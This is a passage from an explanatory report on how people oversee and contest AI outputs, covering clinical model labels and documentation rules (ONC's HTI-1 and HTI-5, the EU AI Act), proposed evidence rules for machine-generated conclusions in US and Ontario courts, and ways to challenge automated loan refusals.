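The field on inappropriate settings is the most useful for a single case. If the woman has already had sepsis during this stay, the nurse has a good reason to disregard the score. But most patients won't fall under either exclusion, and for them the most useful information on the label is the performance figure. It helps to know that one flag in five is correct, because a nurse who expected nine in ten would put far too much pressure on the physician. But the figure is an average over every flag above the threshold, so the label gives the same 20 per cent for a patient who barely crosses it as for one with a very high score, who is more likely to have sepsis.

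The performance table is also easy to misread. For one set of older patient records, it lists a sepsis rate of 18.9 per cent but shows that only 14 per cent of the model's flags were right. If both figures counted the same thing, picking patients at random would work better than the model. The first figure presumably counts patients and the second counts the model's hourly predictions, but a nurse shouldn't have to work that out. The paper proposes the label without testing whether clinicians understand it.

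### What developers leave out

The Duke label is unusually candid, perhaps because the people who built the model also invented the format. *Assessment of Adherence to Reporting Guidelines by Commonly Used Clinical Prediction Models From a Single Vendor* (Lu, Callahan and colleagues, 2022) examined the documents for 12 models from Epic, a leading American supplier of electronic health records. It combined 15 published guidelines into a list of 220 items that a developer might report. The median document covered 39 per cent of the items that applied to it.

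European products did no better. *A trustworthy AI reality-check* (Fehr, Citro and colleagues, 2024) scored the public documentation of 14 radiology products approved for sale in the EU. Scores ranged from 6.4 to 60.9 per cent, with a median of 29.1. Hospitals that buy these products may receive more documentation, so the scores reflect what an outsider can find out.

Standard documents about an AI system tend to leave out what an overseer would look for first. In *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) analysed model cards on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Developers usually described the training, but fewer than one in five cards had anything in the section on limitations, and about as few had anything in the section on evaluation. Developers have to describe the training anyway so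 that others can build on the model, but a list of its failures mostly helps people who might decide against using it, which is the usual argument for making disclosure compulsory.

### "Show me the source attributes!"

The United States made such documentation compulsory for some health software, and is now reversing that decision. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies electronic health record systems. Hospitals and doctors have a strong reason to buy certified systems, because their payments from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, partly depend on it.

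In January 2024 ONC (2024) published a rule, HTI-1, with new requirements for software that supports clinical decisions. By 31 December 2024, developers of certified systems had to disclose 31 *source attributes* for every predictive tool they supplied with those systems. These include the tool's developer and funder, its output, its intended and out-of-scope uses, and descriptions of the training and test data, according to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024). Developers had to write in plain language, but they could put the information behind a link, and experiments with probability words suggest that most people would never look there.

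The rule also had an important gap, because developers could mark some attributes as not available, including the results of outside validation. Buyers have good reason to want those results. In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis model on their own patients and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, even though it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all hospital stays. Epic had reported considerably better figures.

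As the deadline approached, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) urged clinicians to tell their managers and software suppliers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later, ONC proposed abolishing these attributes. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the proposal drew more than 6,400 comments and that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements unchanged.

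ONC published the final version, HTI-5, on 28 October 2026. It removes 14 certification criteria instead of the proposed 34. But it still removes the source attributes and the duty to manage the risks of predictive tools, as National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* explains. The removal takes effect on 28 December 2026.

### Did anyone read them?

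ONC gave its reasons in the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2025), the US government's official journal. Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or the technical background to use the information. ONC also had no publicly available evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had accessed, recorded or modified a source attribute. In 2024 it had estimated that disclosure would save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to use better sepsis models, but it now saw no sign of those savings. Developers also complained, with some justification, that the rule applied to them but not to other technology companies selling similar tools. ONC also wanted to reduce the burden on innovation, and a presidential order of January 2025 required agencies to review rules that might hold back American AI.

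The lack of evidence that anyone used source attributes is a weaker argument than it sounds, because nobody seems to have counted. In the same proposal, ONC cites developers' reports that Epic's customers had reconciled 66 million medications from patients' incoming records. Developers can evidently count what clinicians do with their software, so ONC could have asked them to count how often anyone opened a source attribute. A single year was also a short time for hospitals to replace a sepsis model and for researchers to publish the results. On the other hand, the $3 billion was a forecast, and the people who wanted to keep the rule had no better evidence that it was working.

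California's attorney general gave the fullest reply, in a letter opposing the change (California Department of Justice, 2026). The letter draws on the department's inquiry into hospital algorithms, opened in August 2022. Many hospitals said they relied on a supplier's own assurance that its tools were ethical and unbiased. They also said that important details were hidden behind "proprietary walls". The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI, an association of health systems and technology companies, in which about 90 per cent of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. California argued that if providers found the documents hard to use, ONC should improve them.

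This shows that hospitals want information, but not that they read the documents they got. The inquiry began before the rule existed, and people who join an association for responsible AI are likely to call transparency important. Neither side could cite figures on how many people read the documents.

The two sides were also partly thinking of different readers. ONC's strongest evidence is about clinicians in the middle of treating patients, and the sepsis label suggests ONC is right that they can't do much with such a document. California was more concerned with hospitals choosing what to buy, where a single careful reader may be enough. The letter describes an algorithm that hospitals and insurers used to select patients for extra care. It predicted costs as a stand-in for medical need, so it underestimated the needs of Black patients, whose care tended to cost less because they had less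 access to it. A purchasing committee member who read "output: predicted cost" could have objected before the hospital scored anyone, while a doctor looking at one patient's low score would have had little chance of noticing the problem.

Without the rule, hospitals will have to ask for this information themselves. According to Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026), commenters warned ONC that the work would move from developers to their customers. ONC replied that customers were probably already paying for the removed functions. It also assumed that developers would spend their savings on innovation, so hospitals shouldn't expect lower prices. A large hospital group can require disclosure in its contracts, but a small rural hospital may lack the bargaining power to do so, or anyone to read what the developer discloses.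 Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026) reports that ONC may address AI oversight again in its next rule, though it is unclear whether that rule would require new disclosures.

### Europe waits for its standards

The EU is moving slowly in the other direction. Article 13 of the AI Act requires information on accuracy and limitations but doesn't set a format. Before the Act was final, Calero Valdez, Heine and colleagues objected in *The European commitment to human-centered technology* that it didn't specify how detailed this information must be or what methods providers could use to produce it. The final text doesn't specify either.

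*Harmonised standards* are supposed to answer them. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the European Commission's request. Once the Commission lists one in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows it complies with the parts of the law it covers. A provider may use another method but must then show that it is good enough. Urquhart, McGarry and Crabtree (2022), in *Legal Provocations for HCI*, point out that under the 2021 proposal for the Act, standards also helped determine whether a provider could assess its own system or needed an outside body to do it. The final Act keeps this link for biometric systems, such as face recognition.

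The Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. Their first draft to reach public consultation, in October 2025, concerned quality management. Another draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and was still unfinished at the end of 2025. The Commission gave the delay as a main reason for postponing the Act's high-risk duties.

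A standard could end the uncertainty about which fields to fill in, and a required field for limitations would be harder to leave blank. But more information may not improve oversight. Calero Valdez and colleagues warn that large amounts of it can persuade users to judge a result favourably without checking its accuracy. A provider worried about fines has a strong incentive to include too much, and a standard that only listed required contents would encourage this. A better standard would also require a test in which intended overseers read the instructions and then have to recognise cases in which they shouldn't rely on the system.

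### Do the documents change decisions?

No published trial seems to have compared the decisions about patients made by clinicians who were given a model card, a Model Facts label or source attributes with those made by clinicians who were given nothing. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of decisions.

Liang and colleagues wrote detailed model cards for 42 popular models that had sparse cards or none, and saw a moderate rise in weekly downloads. So a card may influence which model a developer picks, though the rise doesn't show that developers made better choices.

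In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) tested the effect of a single accuracy figure. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with a model's help. They followed the model more when they were told it was more accurate, but the figure mattered less once they had seen how well the model did. This suggests that people take in a number from a document, and that it matters most before they have experience of their own. The number matters for longer where overseers never find out whether an output was right, as is common for passport officers.

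A single average can only raise or lower an overseer's trust in every output equally. This is the main limit of standard documents, and more decimal places or a larger test set won't remove it.

Defenders of documentation can reply that a good document also describes where the system does badly, so overseers know when to distrust it or ask for help. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested a similar claim in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*. Their 225 participants classified satellite images, identified birds or judged whether reviews were fake, with an AI system's help. Some also got short descriptions of how the system performed on particular kinds of cases. The descriptions could make participants more accurate by helping them catch more of the system's failures and rely on it more where it was strong.

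This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of model cards. The participants saw each description while judging the cases it applied to, whereas a nurse would have to remember a line from a label she may have read months ago. The hospital could build some of the warnings into its software so that she doesn't have to remember them. The health record already shows whether a patient is in intensive care or has had sepsis during this stay, so the program could withhold the score or attach the warning whenever one of the label's exclusions applies.

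Other warnings depend on information that isn't in the record, so the overseer needs someone to ask. Article 13 requires the document to include the provider's contact details. But a nurse who doubts a score at three in the morning needs to be able to call a colleague in her own hospital who has read the document and can tell her whether its warnings apply to the patient.

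## Must an expert explain a machine's conclusion in court?

Jurors have to decide from the evidence the two sides present, and their verdict may send somebody to prison. A nurse who doubts a sepsis score can examine the patient or phone a colleague, but jurors can't run the software again or look up how often it is wrong. Courts rely on the opposing side to expose mistakes, which works only if that side can examine whatever produced the conclusion. The opposing lawyer can question a human expert. Since 2023, a committee of American judges and lawyers has been trying to decide what should happen when a program produced the conclusion and no witness can explain how.

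### Questions for a witness, questions for a program

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony. Before an expert's opinion reaches the jury, the judge must find that it more likely than not meets the rule's four requirements, (a) to (d). If a patient sues a hospital for missing a tumour, her lawyer could call a radiologist to testify that the tumour was visible on a scan, or submit a diagnostic program's report with the same finding.

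| Rule 702 requirement | What the hospital's lawyer can ask the radiologist | What the lawyer needs to test the program |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the jury | What can you see here that a juror can't? | An explanation of what the output measures |
| (b) Sufficient facts or data | Did you look at the earlier scans? | The images that went in, and a description of the training data |
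| (c) Reliable principles and methods | How often is this way of reading a scan wrong? | Error rates and validation studies, preferably by outsiders |
| (d) Reliable application to this case | Why did you rule out scar tissue? | A log of this run, or a chance to repeat it |

The middle column is *cross-examination*, in which the opposing lawyer questions a witness under oath. A radiologist under cross-examination may concede that she never saw the earlier scans, or have to explain why she said the opposite in another case. The lawyer can't get such admissions from a program, and so depends on documents and access that the other side or the software company may not want to give.

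The hearsay rule keeps out many statements made outside court because nobody can question the person who made them. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that this rule probably doesn't cover AI, since its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Jesse Furman, a federal judge, chairs the committee, which drafts changes to the evidence rules.

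Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley who has advised the committee, suggested other remedies in *Machine Testimony* (2017), such as giving the opposing side access to the program before trial so it can try different inputs. A lawyer who does this may learn more than from questioning a well-prepared witness, but she needs time and usually her own expert.

### The gap that Rule 707 was meant to close

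Rule 702 covers witnesses, but a program's report can reach a jury without an expert. A party can submit the report with a certificate confirming where it came from, or call an ordinary witness, such as a person who, in Furman's example, "pressed the button" on a face recognition search and doesn't know how the system works. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that a party offering an AI-generated estimate of damages today usually has to show only that it is relevant and authentic. This creates a bad incentive, because a party may do better without an expert if the expert would struggle to defend its software.

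The committee responded with a new Rule 707. The published version applied to "machine-generated evidence" that a party offers without an expert witness. If Rule 702 would have covered the same conclusion from a witness, the judge could admit the machine's output only if it met Rule 702's requirements (a) to (d). Rule 707 exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers and scales.

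The committee voted 8–1 on 2 May 2025 to publish this text for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting, as National Law Review reports. It had received 59 written comments by the February 2026 deadline. Only three supported the rule as written, 27 supported it with changes, and 27 opposed it.

### Objections from every side

Many commenters disliked the term "machine-generated". The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, applauded the aim but warned that the text would let in more unreliable evidence. It also noted that a computer printout is literally machine-generated. Trial lawyers made a similar complaint in the American Association for Justice's *Proposed Rule 707 Machine Generated Evidence* (2026). According to National Law Review, the lawyers feared that judges would demand expert-level proof for surveillance footage and location data, which courts now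 admit routinely.

The Justice Department wanted no rule. Its representative, Elizabeth Shapiro, told the committee that judges could already require an expert under their general power to control how parties present evidence. She also said the problem had not yet appeared in court.

Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, replied that defenders were already seeing such evidence. She gave the example of Cellebrite, a tool police use to extract data from phones. She said a plain copy of a phone's contents may not need an expert, but if somebody feeds the copy into an AI tool to find patterns or infer relationships, the result is an opinion. Roth made the same distinction between extracting messages and deciding who counts as a "key contact". She said that under the present rules, a judge could admit the second kind of conclusion through an ordinary witness with no Rule 702 scrutiny,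 which she called untenable.

Owens and Roth make the stronger argument. The department's solution works only if the judge chooses to ask for an expert and a defence lawyer notices that there is something to object to. The department is also an interested party, since prosecutors present much of the forensic software evidence in criminal cases. But nobody has shown how common the problem is. The judiciary's research centre surveyed federal trial judges, and only 15 of the 931 who replied had encountered a challenge to evidence as a deepfake, meaning a fabrication made with AI. That survey was about fakes, so it doesn't measure how often parties openly submit AI conclusions without an expert. Those cases may be hard to count, because a conclusion admitted without objection may leave no ruling.

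### Who pays for the expert?

Some commenters warned that the rule would require expensive technical experts and create an "uneven playing field" (quoted in National Law Review) between rich and poor litigants. A poor defendant may need an expert to attack an AI conclusion whether or not the rule exists, but may also want to submit an AI conclusion as evidence. Steptoe's *AI In The Courtroom* (2026) describes a hypothetical fraud trial in which the defence offers an AI-produced accounting report to show that the government's theory doesn't fit the data. Such a report might cost far less than a forensic accountant, but having to hire an expert to vouch for it would use up the saving.

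Late disclosure makes this worse. In testimony for the committee's *Hearing on Proposed Amendments to Rule 609 and new Rule 707* (2026), the lawyer Robert Friedman said that civil litigants must normally disclose a detailed report from each expert well before trial. The published Rule 707 set no such duty for a machine's conclusion offered without an expert. The opposing side might see only a line on an exhibit list, and then have only weeks to find someone who understands the software. A person suing her landlord can't do that, though a large company probably can.

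Another witness at that hearing, Mark Abramowitz, asked whether a company like OpenAI would have to hand over its source code and training material whenever a small firm's product used ChatGPT in the background. Companies that sell forensic tools resist this kind of disclosure, and a litigant who bought the product may be unable to provide it. A strict rule would exclude some good evidence because the person offering it has no control over the developer.

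Other critics feared that the rule would displace human experts. Lawyers who submitted an AI report without expert testimony had been exploiting a gap in the rules, but Rule 707 would set official conditions for doing so. A lawyer whose expert was nervous or too expensive might then prefer a program, which can't falter under questioning. The committee replied in its explanatory note that it did not intend to encourage this.

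### An expert for the judge but not the jury

The committee considered three redrafts in May 2026. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the AI was reliable. Another also required an expert at trial, so the opposing lawyer would have somebody to cross-examine. Members preferred the third, under which the judge "ordinarily" needs an expert's explanation but in exceptional circumstances may accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

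This version replaces "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and drops the exemption for simple instruments. The other side must get reasonable notice. The draft note tells judges to consider, among other things:

- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anybody has validated the system in similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether somebody can reproduce the output
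- whether organisations independent of the developer have evaluated the system, and whether the opponent has access to it
- whether the opponent has learned as much about the process as a human expert would have had to disclose

The list is good, and its point about independent evaluation is particularly useful because some developers allow only chosen researchers to test their products. But the expert might appear only before the judge. Roth noted that the draft speaks of "providing" an expert, which might mean only a written statement. Once the judge is satisfied, the party can show the output to the jury without calling an expert. The note concedes that the inability to cross-examine is then "a concern", and suggests that the judge warn jurors not to assume the output is reliable just because a machine produced it. Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration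 by the Advisory Committee* later asked whether a party can meaningfully test such evidence at trial without an expert to question.

In practice, most scrutiny of the program would happen at the judge's hearing. This has some advantages, because a judge hears many such disputes and can spend a day on error rates. However, jurors don't see the hearing, so a hospital that lost there would have to find its own expert to explain the program's weaknesses to them.

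On 7 May the committee decided not to send the redraft out for another round of comments, because it wanted to hear first from technical experts and practising lawyers. It met them in Boston on 15 October. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that the panellists struggled to separate "AI-generated" conclusions from "ordinary uses of software". The redraft's definition, which Congress wrote for another purpose, won't settle this. It covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people, which includes route planners. The drafters had to exempt facts so well established that courts accept them without proof, and gave distances on Google Maps as an example.

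By early November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the whole AI project, according to Overley (2026). The committee that oversees Furman's will next meet on 5 January 2027. If the drafters go ahead, they will still have to publish the new text for comment. Furman expected a deepfake rule published in summer 2026 to take effect in December 2028 at the earliest, so a Rule 707 published a year later would presumably take effect no earlier than the end of 2029.

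### Ontario asks about the prompt

Ontario is moving faster, though its proposals cover only civil cases. Wilbur (2026), in *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*, describes two main rules. If a party acknowledges that AI produced evidence, the court may require the party to identify the system, the training data, the inputs and the prompts, and to show that the result is valid and reliable. If a party hasn't disclosed AI's role and the court finds that AI generated the evidence, the court presumes it inadmissible.

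The attention to prompts improves on the American draft, which tells judges to examine a system's inputs but doesn't mention how a user words a question. Justice Peter Lauwers, who chairs the Ontario committee, gives the example of asking an AI system to compare an employee's productivity with that of colleagues, or to compare the employee's *lack* of productivity. The two prompts would produce different reports about the same person, and a juror who saw a report without its prompt wouldn't know that the wording had biased it.

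Prompts may also reveal a lawyer's strategy, which Canadian law protects. Lauwers would let parties keep their prompts secret, but would let judges exclude the evidence if they do. This seems fair, since a party who wants to keep its strategy private can use a different kind of evidence. But because the decision is left to the individual judge, two judges may well treat the same refusal to disclose prompts differently.

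Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) lists the four proposals the committee consulted on in 2025. One concerned AI outputs inside an expert's report, which Rule 707 wouldn't cover because an expert is present. The Toronto Lawyers' Association objected, much as the Justice Department had, that existing law could already deal with AI evidence. The committee heavily amended its proposals and sent them to the province's attorney general, but the final text had not appeared by 18 November.

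### The expert who repeats the output

Requiring an expert helps only if the expert knows something about the output. In *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a trust in Saratoga County, New York, a financial expert offered Microsoft's chatbot Copilot as a check on his calculation of damages. The judge put a question about the investment to Copilot on three court computers and got three answers, ranging from about $948,000 to about $951,000. The difference of about 0.3 per cent hardly mattered for the damages, but the expert couldn't remember what he had typed, name Copilot's sources or explain how it worked, so he couldn't say what it had checked.

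American courts already limit how far an expert may repeat another person's findings. In *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), as Furman summarises it, the Supreme Court held that a forensic expert violated a defendant's right to confront witnesses by disclosing an absent analyst's testimonial statements to the jury. The prosecution can avoid this by calling the analyst. If a program produced the findings, there is no analyst to call, and the defence can question only the testifying expert.

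Rule 702 should exclude testimony from an expert who only reads out a result, since she can't show that the method is reliable. A harder case is a well-qualified expert who looked at the output before forming her own opinion. Christina Cambo, a lawyer who testified about Rule 707, warned that a radiologist could rely on an AI diagnostic tool and bring its conclusion into court through her testimony. The radiologist might believe she had judged the scan for herself, but in a mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions often misled even very experienced radiologists.

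England may require more openness about the use of AI. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil justice in England and Wales, has recommended AI declarations for witnesses and experts, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026). With a declaration, the opposing lawyer at least knows to ask about the software. It would help more if the expert also had to record her opinion before looking at the output, because the lawyer could then ask what had changed.

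The American draft note says that a judge should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, but it allows an expert to overcome this by describing how the system was trained and producing validation studies with a low error rate. That is the right compromise for a deep learning model, which not even its developers can explain weight by weight. The expert should still have to explain why the validation studies apply to the case, because a program that does well on clear scans from one hospital may do badly on a blurred scan from another.

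### What the defence got to see

Two disputes over TrueAllele, a DNA program from Cybergenetics, show how differently courts treat requests for access. The program estimates whether a suspect's DNA is part of a mixture from several people and reports the result as a likelihood ratio.

In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey murder case, the defence wanted TrueAllele's source code for a hearing on whether the program was reliable enough to use. The company offered to let the defence inspect the code, but on terms that the defence's experts considered too restrictive for a proper test. The appeals court ordered access to the code and related documents under a protective order, which bars the defence from disclosing trade secrets. Access alone is not much use to a poor defendant, because the program has about 170,000 lines of code and one person reading ten lines an hour would need more than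 eight years to get through it.

New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *People v. Wakefield* (2022). John Wakefield's lawyers never got the program's code, but they did cross-examine Mark Perlin, who had developed the program and co-written several of the studies supporting it. The court held that this satisfied Wakefield's right to confront the witnesses against him, and that scientists in the field generally accepted the method. Perlin could explain the software better than almost any other witness, but he had a commercial interest in it, and a lawyer without the code could not check his description against what the program did.

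Good validation studies are probably more useful to most defendants than source code. They show how often the program is wrong on samples with known answers, and a lawyer can question a witness about that error rate. But they can miss a fault that affects only unusual samples. In 2016 Valerie Caproni, a federal judge who now sits on Furman's committee, ordered New York City's crime laboratory to disclose the code of its own DNA program. A defence expert found that the program dropped some data from its calculations without necessarily telling the user. The laboratory maintained that its results were reliable.

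In *State v. Arteaga* (2023), New Jersey detectives investigating an armed robbery sent an image from security footage to the New York police, whose face recognition software returned Francisco Arteaga as a possible match. Witnesses then picked him from a set of photographs. His lawyers asked for information including the program's name, its error rates, any edits to the image and the full candidate list. The appeals court held that the defence was entitled to information about the software's identity, design, specifications and operation, and about the database it had searched.

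The candidate list may be the most valuable item for a defence lawyer, because she can understand it without technical training and it might show that the software ranked somebody else higher. Rule 707 would probably not have helped Arteaga, because it covers AI evidence that a party offers at trial. A prosecutor who treats a face match as an investigative lead can leave it out and present the witnesses instead, even though the match may have put the suspect in front of them. Only a duty to disclose the search, like the one the New Jersey court imposed, covers a machine's conclusion that is never presented in court.

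### Can jurors spot a weak method?

The Supreme Court's leading decision on expert evidence, *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), assumes that cross-examination and opposing evidence can deal with "shaky but admissible" evidence. Psychologists have tested this assumption by giving mock jurors a trial in which an expert relies on either a sound study or a flawed one.

Without help, jurors notice few of the flaws in a study. In *Can Jurors Recognize Missing Control Groups, Confounds, and Experimenter Bias in Psychological Science?*, McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez (2009) found that people eligible for jury service rated a study lower when it had no control group. They missed confounds (outside factors that could explain the result) and experimenter bias (which can arise when the researcher knows which result to hope for).

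An opposing expert doesn't necessarily help jurors judge expert evidence. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors about unreliable expert evidence*, gave mock jurors a written trial in which the defence's expert presented either sound or flawed research. Some also read testimony from a prosecution expert, who in one version criticised the research methods. The opposing testimony made jurors more sceptical of the defence's expert and more likely to convict, but no better at telling sound research from flawed. A party with a good program could likewise lose credibility if its opponent could afford an expert.

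Cross-examination was more effective in Austin and Kovera's *Cross-Examination Educates Jurors About Missing Control Groups in Scientific Evidence* (2015), where scientifically informed questions from the lawyer helped mock jurors take a missing control group into account. This is encouraging, but the result concerns only one flaw, and perhaps an easy one to spot, since jurors in the 2009 experiment had noticed it without help. In all three experiments a human expert described psychological research, so the results may not apply to software.

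If they do, a lawyer needs to know the particular weakness before the trial begins. She could ask a radiologist why the program's validation study included no patients over 70, when her client's opponent is 82. But she can't ask that if she hasn't seen the study, or if the program's report is admitted without a radiologist to question. The warning in the American draft note is a poor substitute, because jurors would hear only that machines make mistakes, without learning of a specific one. The warning might do what the opposing expert did in Levett and Kovera's experiment, and lower their trust in good and bad software alike.

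## Who can contest an AI output, and what do they need to do it?

A defendant who disputes a program's conclusion in court has a judge to hear the challenge and perhaps an expert for the defense lawyer to cross-examine. Most people harmed by an AI output have neither. They have to write to a bank, an employer or a benefits office and persuade someone there to change the decision.

Suppose Lena applies for a loan, and the bank's software estimates an 86 per cent chance that she will repay it. The bank requires more than 90 per cent, so it refuses. She can ask what she must change to get a loan next time, and might be told to pay off her credit card. Changing her circumstances to get a different decision, without claiming that the first was wrong, is called *recourse*. Or she can *contest* the decision by arguing that she would have repaid the loan and that the bank should reverse its refusal.

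Either route may get her a loan, but recourse doesn't correct the bank's mistakes. If her file includes a stranger's debt, she could spend months saving on the bank's advice to make up for money she never owed.

### How a refusal can be wrong

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) compares a bank's decision with two it would make if it knew more. Let y be 1 if Lena would repay and 0 if she wouldn't, and let τ be the bank's threshold, here 0.9.

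| Decision | The bank approves if | What the bank needs |
|---|---|---|
| Right in fact | y = 1 | Knowledge of whether Lena will repay |
| Right on the evidence | p(x) > τ | Her true details, x, and the true chance that someone with those details repays, p(x) |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The details on file, x̃, and the model's estimate, p̂ |

A decision is *normatively contestable* if it differs from the one that is in fact right, and *epistemically contestable* if it differs from the one that is right given the evidence.

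Lena's objection, "I would have repaid", is a claim about y, and it is probably true. If the estimate of 86 per cent is accurate, 86 of every 100 applicants like her would repay, and the bank refuses all 100. But nobody can tell in advance which 14 would default, so the claim alone won't change the bank's decision. Lena has to show that the estimate is wrong or that it leaves something out.

She could also argue that the threshold is too strict or that the model discriminates. Freiesleben and colleagues set such disputes aside and hold the bank to its own rules. The choice is practical because people settle most disputes of this kind by negotiation, and a bank will find it hard to dismiss an argument based on its own standards.

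### Evidence that could reverse the decision

Lena's challenge is most likely to succeed if the data is wrong. Suppose her file lists a debt that belongs to another woman with the same name. Lena proves this, somebody runs the model again without the debt, and the estimate rises to 93 per cent. The bank must then approve the loan or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. To make this challenge, Lena needs to see the data on file and to have what Freiesleben and colleagues call *what-if access*, a way to run the model on a limited number of alternative inputs.

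She may also have evidence that the model has no field for, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job. This is *overruling evidence* if considering it would move her across the threshold. The model can't calculate how much the contract should count, so she has to persuade a person, as a student accused of cheating might by showing a professor her early drafts.

Freiesleben and colleagues prove that decisions using more evidence are wrong no more often than decisions using less, provided the probabilities are accurate. The proof holds for a threshold of 50 per cent but not for every threshold. Suppose 100 applicants each have a 94 per cent chance of repaying. A bank with Lena's threshold of 90 per cent approves them all and is wrong about six. If new evidence then divides them into 50 with a 99 per cent chance and 50 with an 89 per cent chance, the bank refuses the second group. About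 45 of that group would have repaid, so the bank makes about 45 mistakes instead of six. It still gains, because its threshold treats one default as equal to nine wrongful refusals. Extra evidence therefore serves the bank's aims but can increase the number of people it wrongly refuses. Lena's case is safer because she will submit only evidence that helps her, but the bank knows this and may discount what she sends.

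Lena could also ask whether a slightly different model would have approved her. Developers make some arbitrary choices when they train a model, such as the random numbers that training starts from. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about individuals, which researchers call *predictive multiplicity*. Suppose the bank trains 100 such models, and 30 approve Lena while 70 refuse her. If she deserves approval, 70 of the models are wrong, and if she doesn't, 30 are. So, provided her details on file are correct:

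chance that a model chosen this way is wrong about Lena ≥ min(30%, 70%) = 30%

Freiesleben and colleagues count this as evidence that can justify a reversal. It seems a better reason for a second look, because it doesn't show which models are wrong, and here most of them refused her. Even if all 100 models refused her, and the formula gave a minimum of zero, they might all share the same mistake.

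### "Had your income been higher"

When a bank refuses a loan, it can give a *counterfactual explanation*, which describes a change that would have led to a different decision. Lena's might read: "If your income had been 300 euros a month higher, we would have approved the loan." This is good advice for her next application, and some researchers have hoped that such explanations would also help people contest decisions.

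Freiesleben and colleagues show why learning what would have changed a decision usually can't prove that the decision was wrong. In one of their examples, applicants have a score between 0 and 1 that equals their true chance of repaying, and the bank requires more than 50 per cent. The model mistakenly doubles every score below 0.5. An applicant with a score of 0.20 is given an estimate of 40 per cent and refused. She then learns that a score of 0.26 would have given her an estimate of 52 per cent and an approval. Her refusal was correct because her true chance of repaying was only 20 per cent, even though it seems unfair that such a small difference should matter. The model's error is that it would approve someone with a 26 per cent chance.

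Two other common kinds of explanation have the same problem. One estimates how each feature influenced the result, and the other lists conditions sufficient for it. Each can reveal an error near the applicant's case, but most models make errors somewhere.

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, test counterfactual explanations against particular kinds of mistakes. These explanations work best for discrimination. "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may by itself be enough to contest a decision. But an employer would also have to check combinations of traits, since a model that rejects a Black woman might accept her only if she were both white and a man. Three traits with one alternative each give seven combinations to check, and ten give 1,023.

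Explanations work less well when the data is wrong. In Huang and Grote's example, a bank rejects Aisha's mortgage application because its records overstate her debts relative to her income. An explanation that mentions this ratio would reveal the error, because she can calculate that her actual ratio is already low enough. But the explanation might mention her savings instead, and then she wouldn't discover the error. The bank could avoid this by showing her the record and asking whether it is right.

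A bank can also choose which counterfactual explanation to give, so it can avoid disputes by choosing a harmless one. Huang and Grote would therefore let applicants test their own alternatives. They accept a limit on attempts because unlimited access could let someone reconstruct the model or infer private information. A case worker would help applicants decide what to try. Without that help, Lena might use up her attempts on her income and job and never test the debt.

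The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because they set different standards of proof. Huang and Grote ask whether the information shows a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, while Freiesleben and colleagues ask whether it justifies reversing the decision. A counterfactual explanation can sometimes justify a review, but it will rarely justify a reversal unless it exposes discrimination or wrong data.

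Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the bank wants to find applicants who will repay, so good evidence helps both the bank and the applicant. Huang and Grote expect the two to be opponents, which is probably closer to the truth for small loans. The bank wants good borrowers, but the profit on an 8,000-euro loan may not cover an hour of a loan officer's time.

### What the loan officer can do

The loan officer could catch the mistake before Lena hears of it, but only if the bank has given the officer the means to act. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) compares arrangements for human oversight using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can work out. It treats the system as a program that can pause and consult an outside source, called an oracle, which here is the officer. A consultation counts as a *real query* if the officer's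 answer can change the set of possible results, and giving the officer an emergency stop isn't enough to make it one.

| What the officer can do | Chiodo and colleagues' term | If she notices the stranger's debt |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the refusal or stop the process | Trivial monitoring | She can block the refusal but can't approve the loan |
| Make one decision at the end | Endpoint action | She can approve the loan but has to guess how much the debt lowered the estimate |
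| Exchange information with the system repeatedly | Involved interaction | She can remove the debt and see a new estimate |

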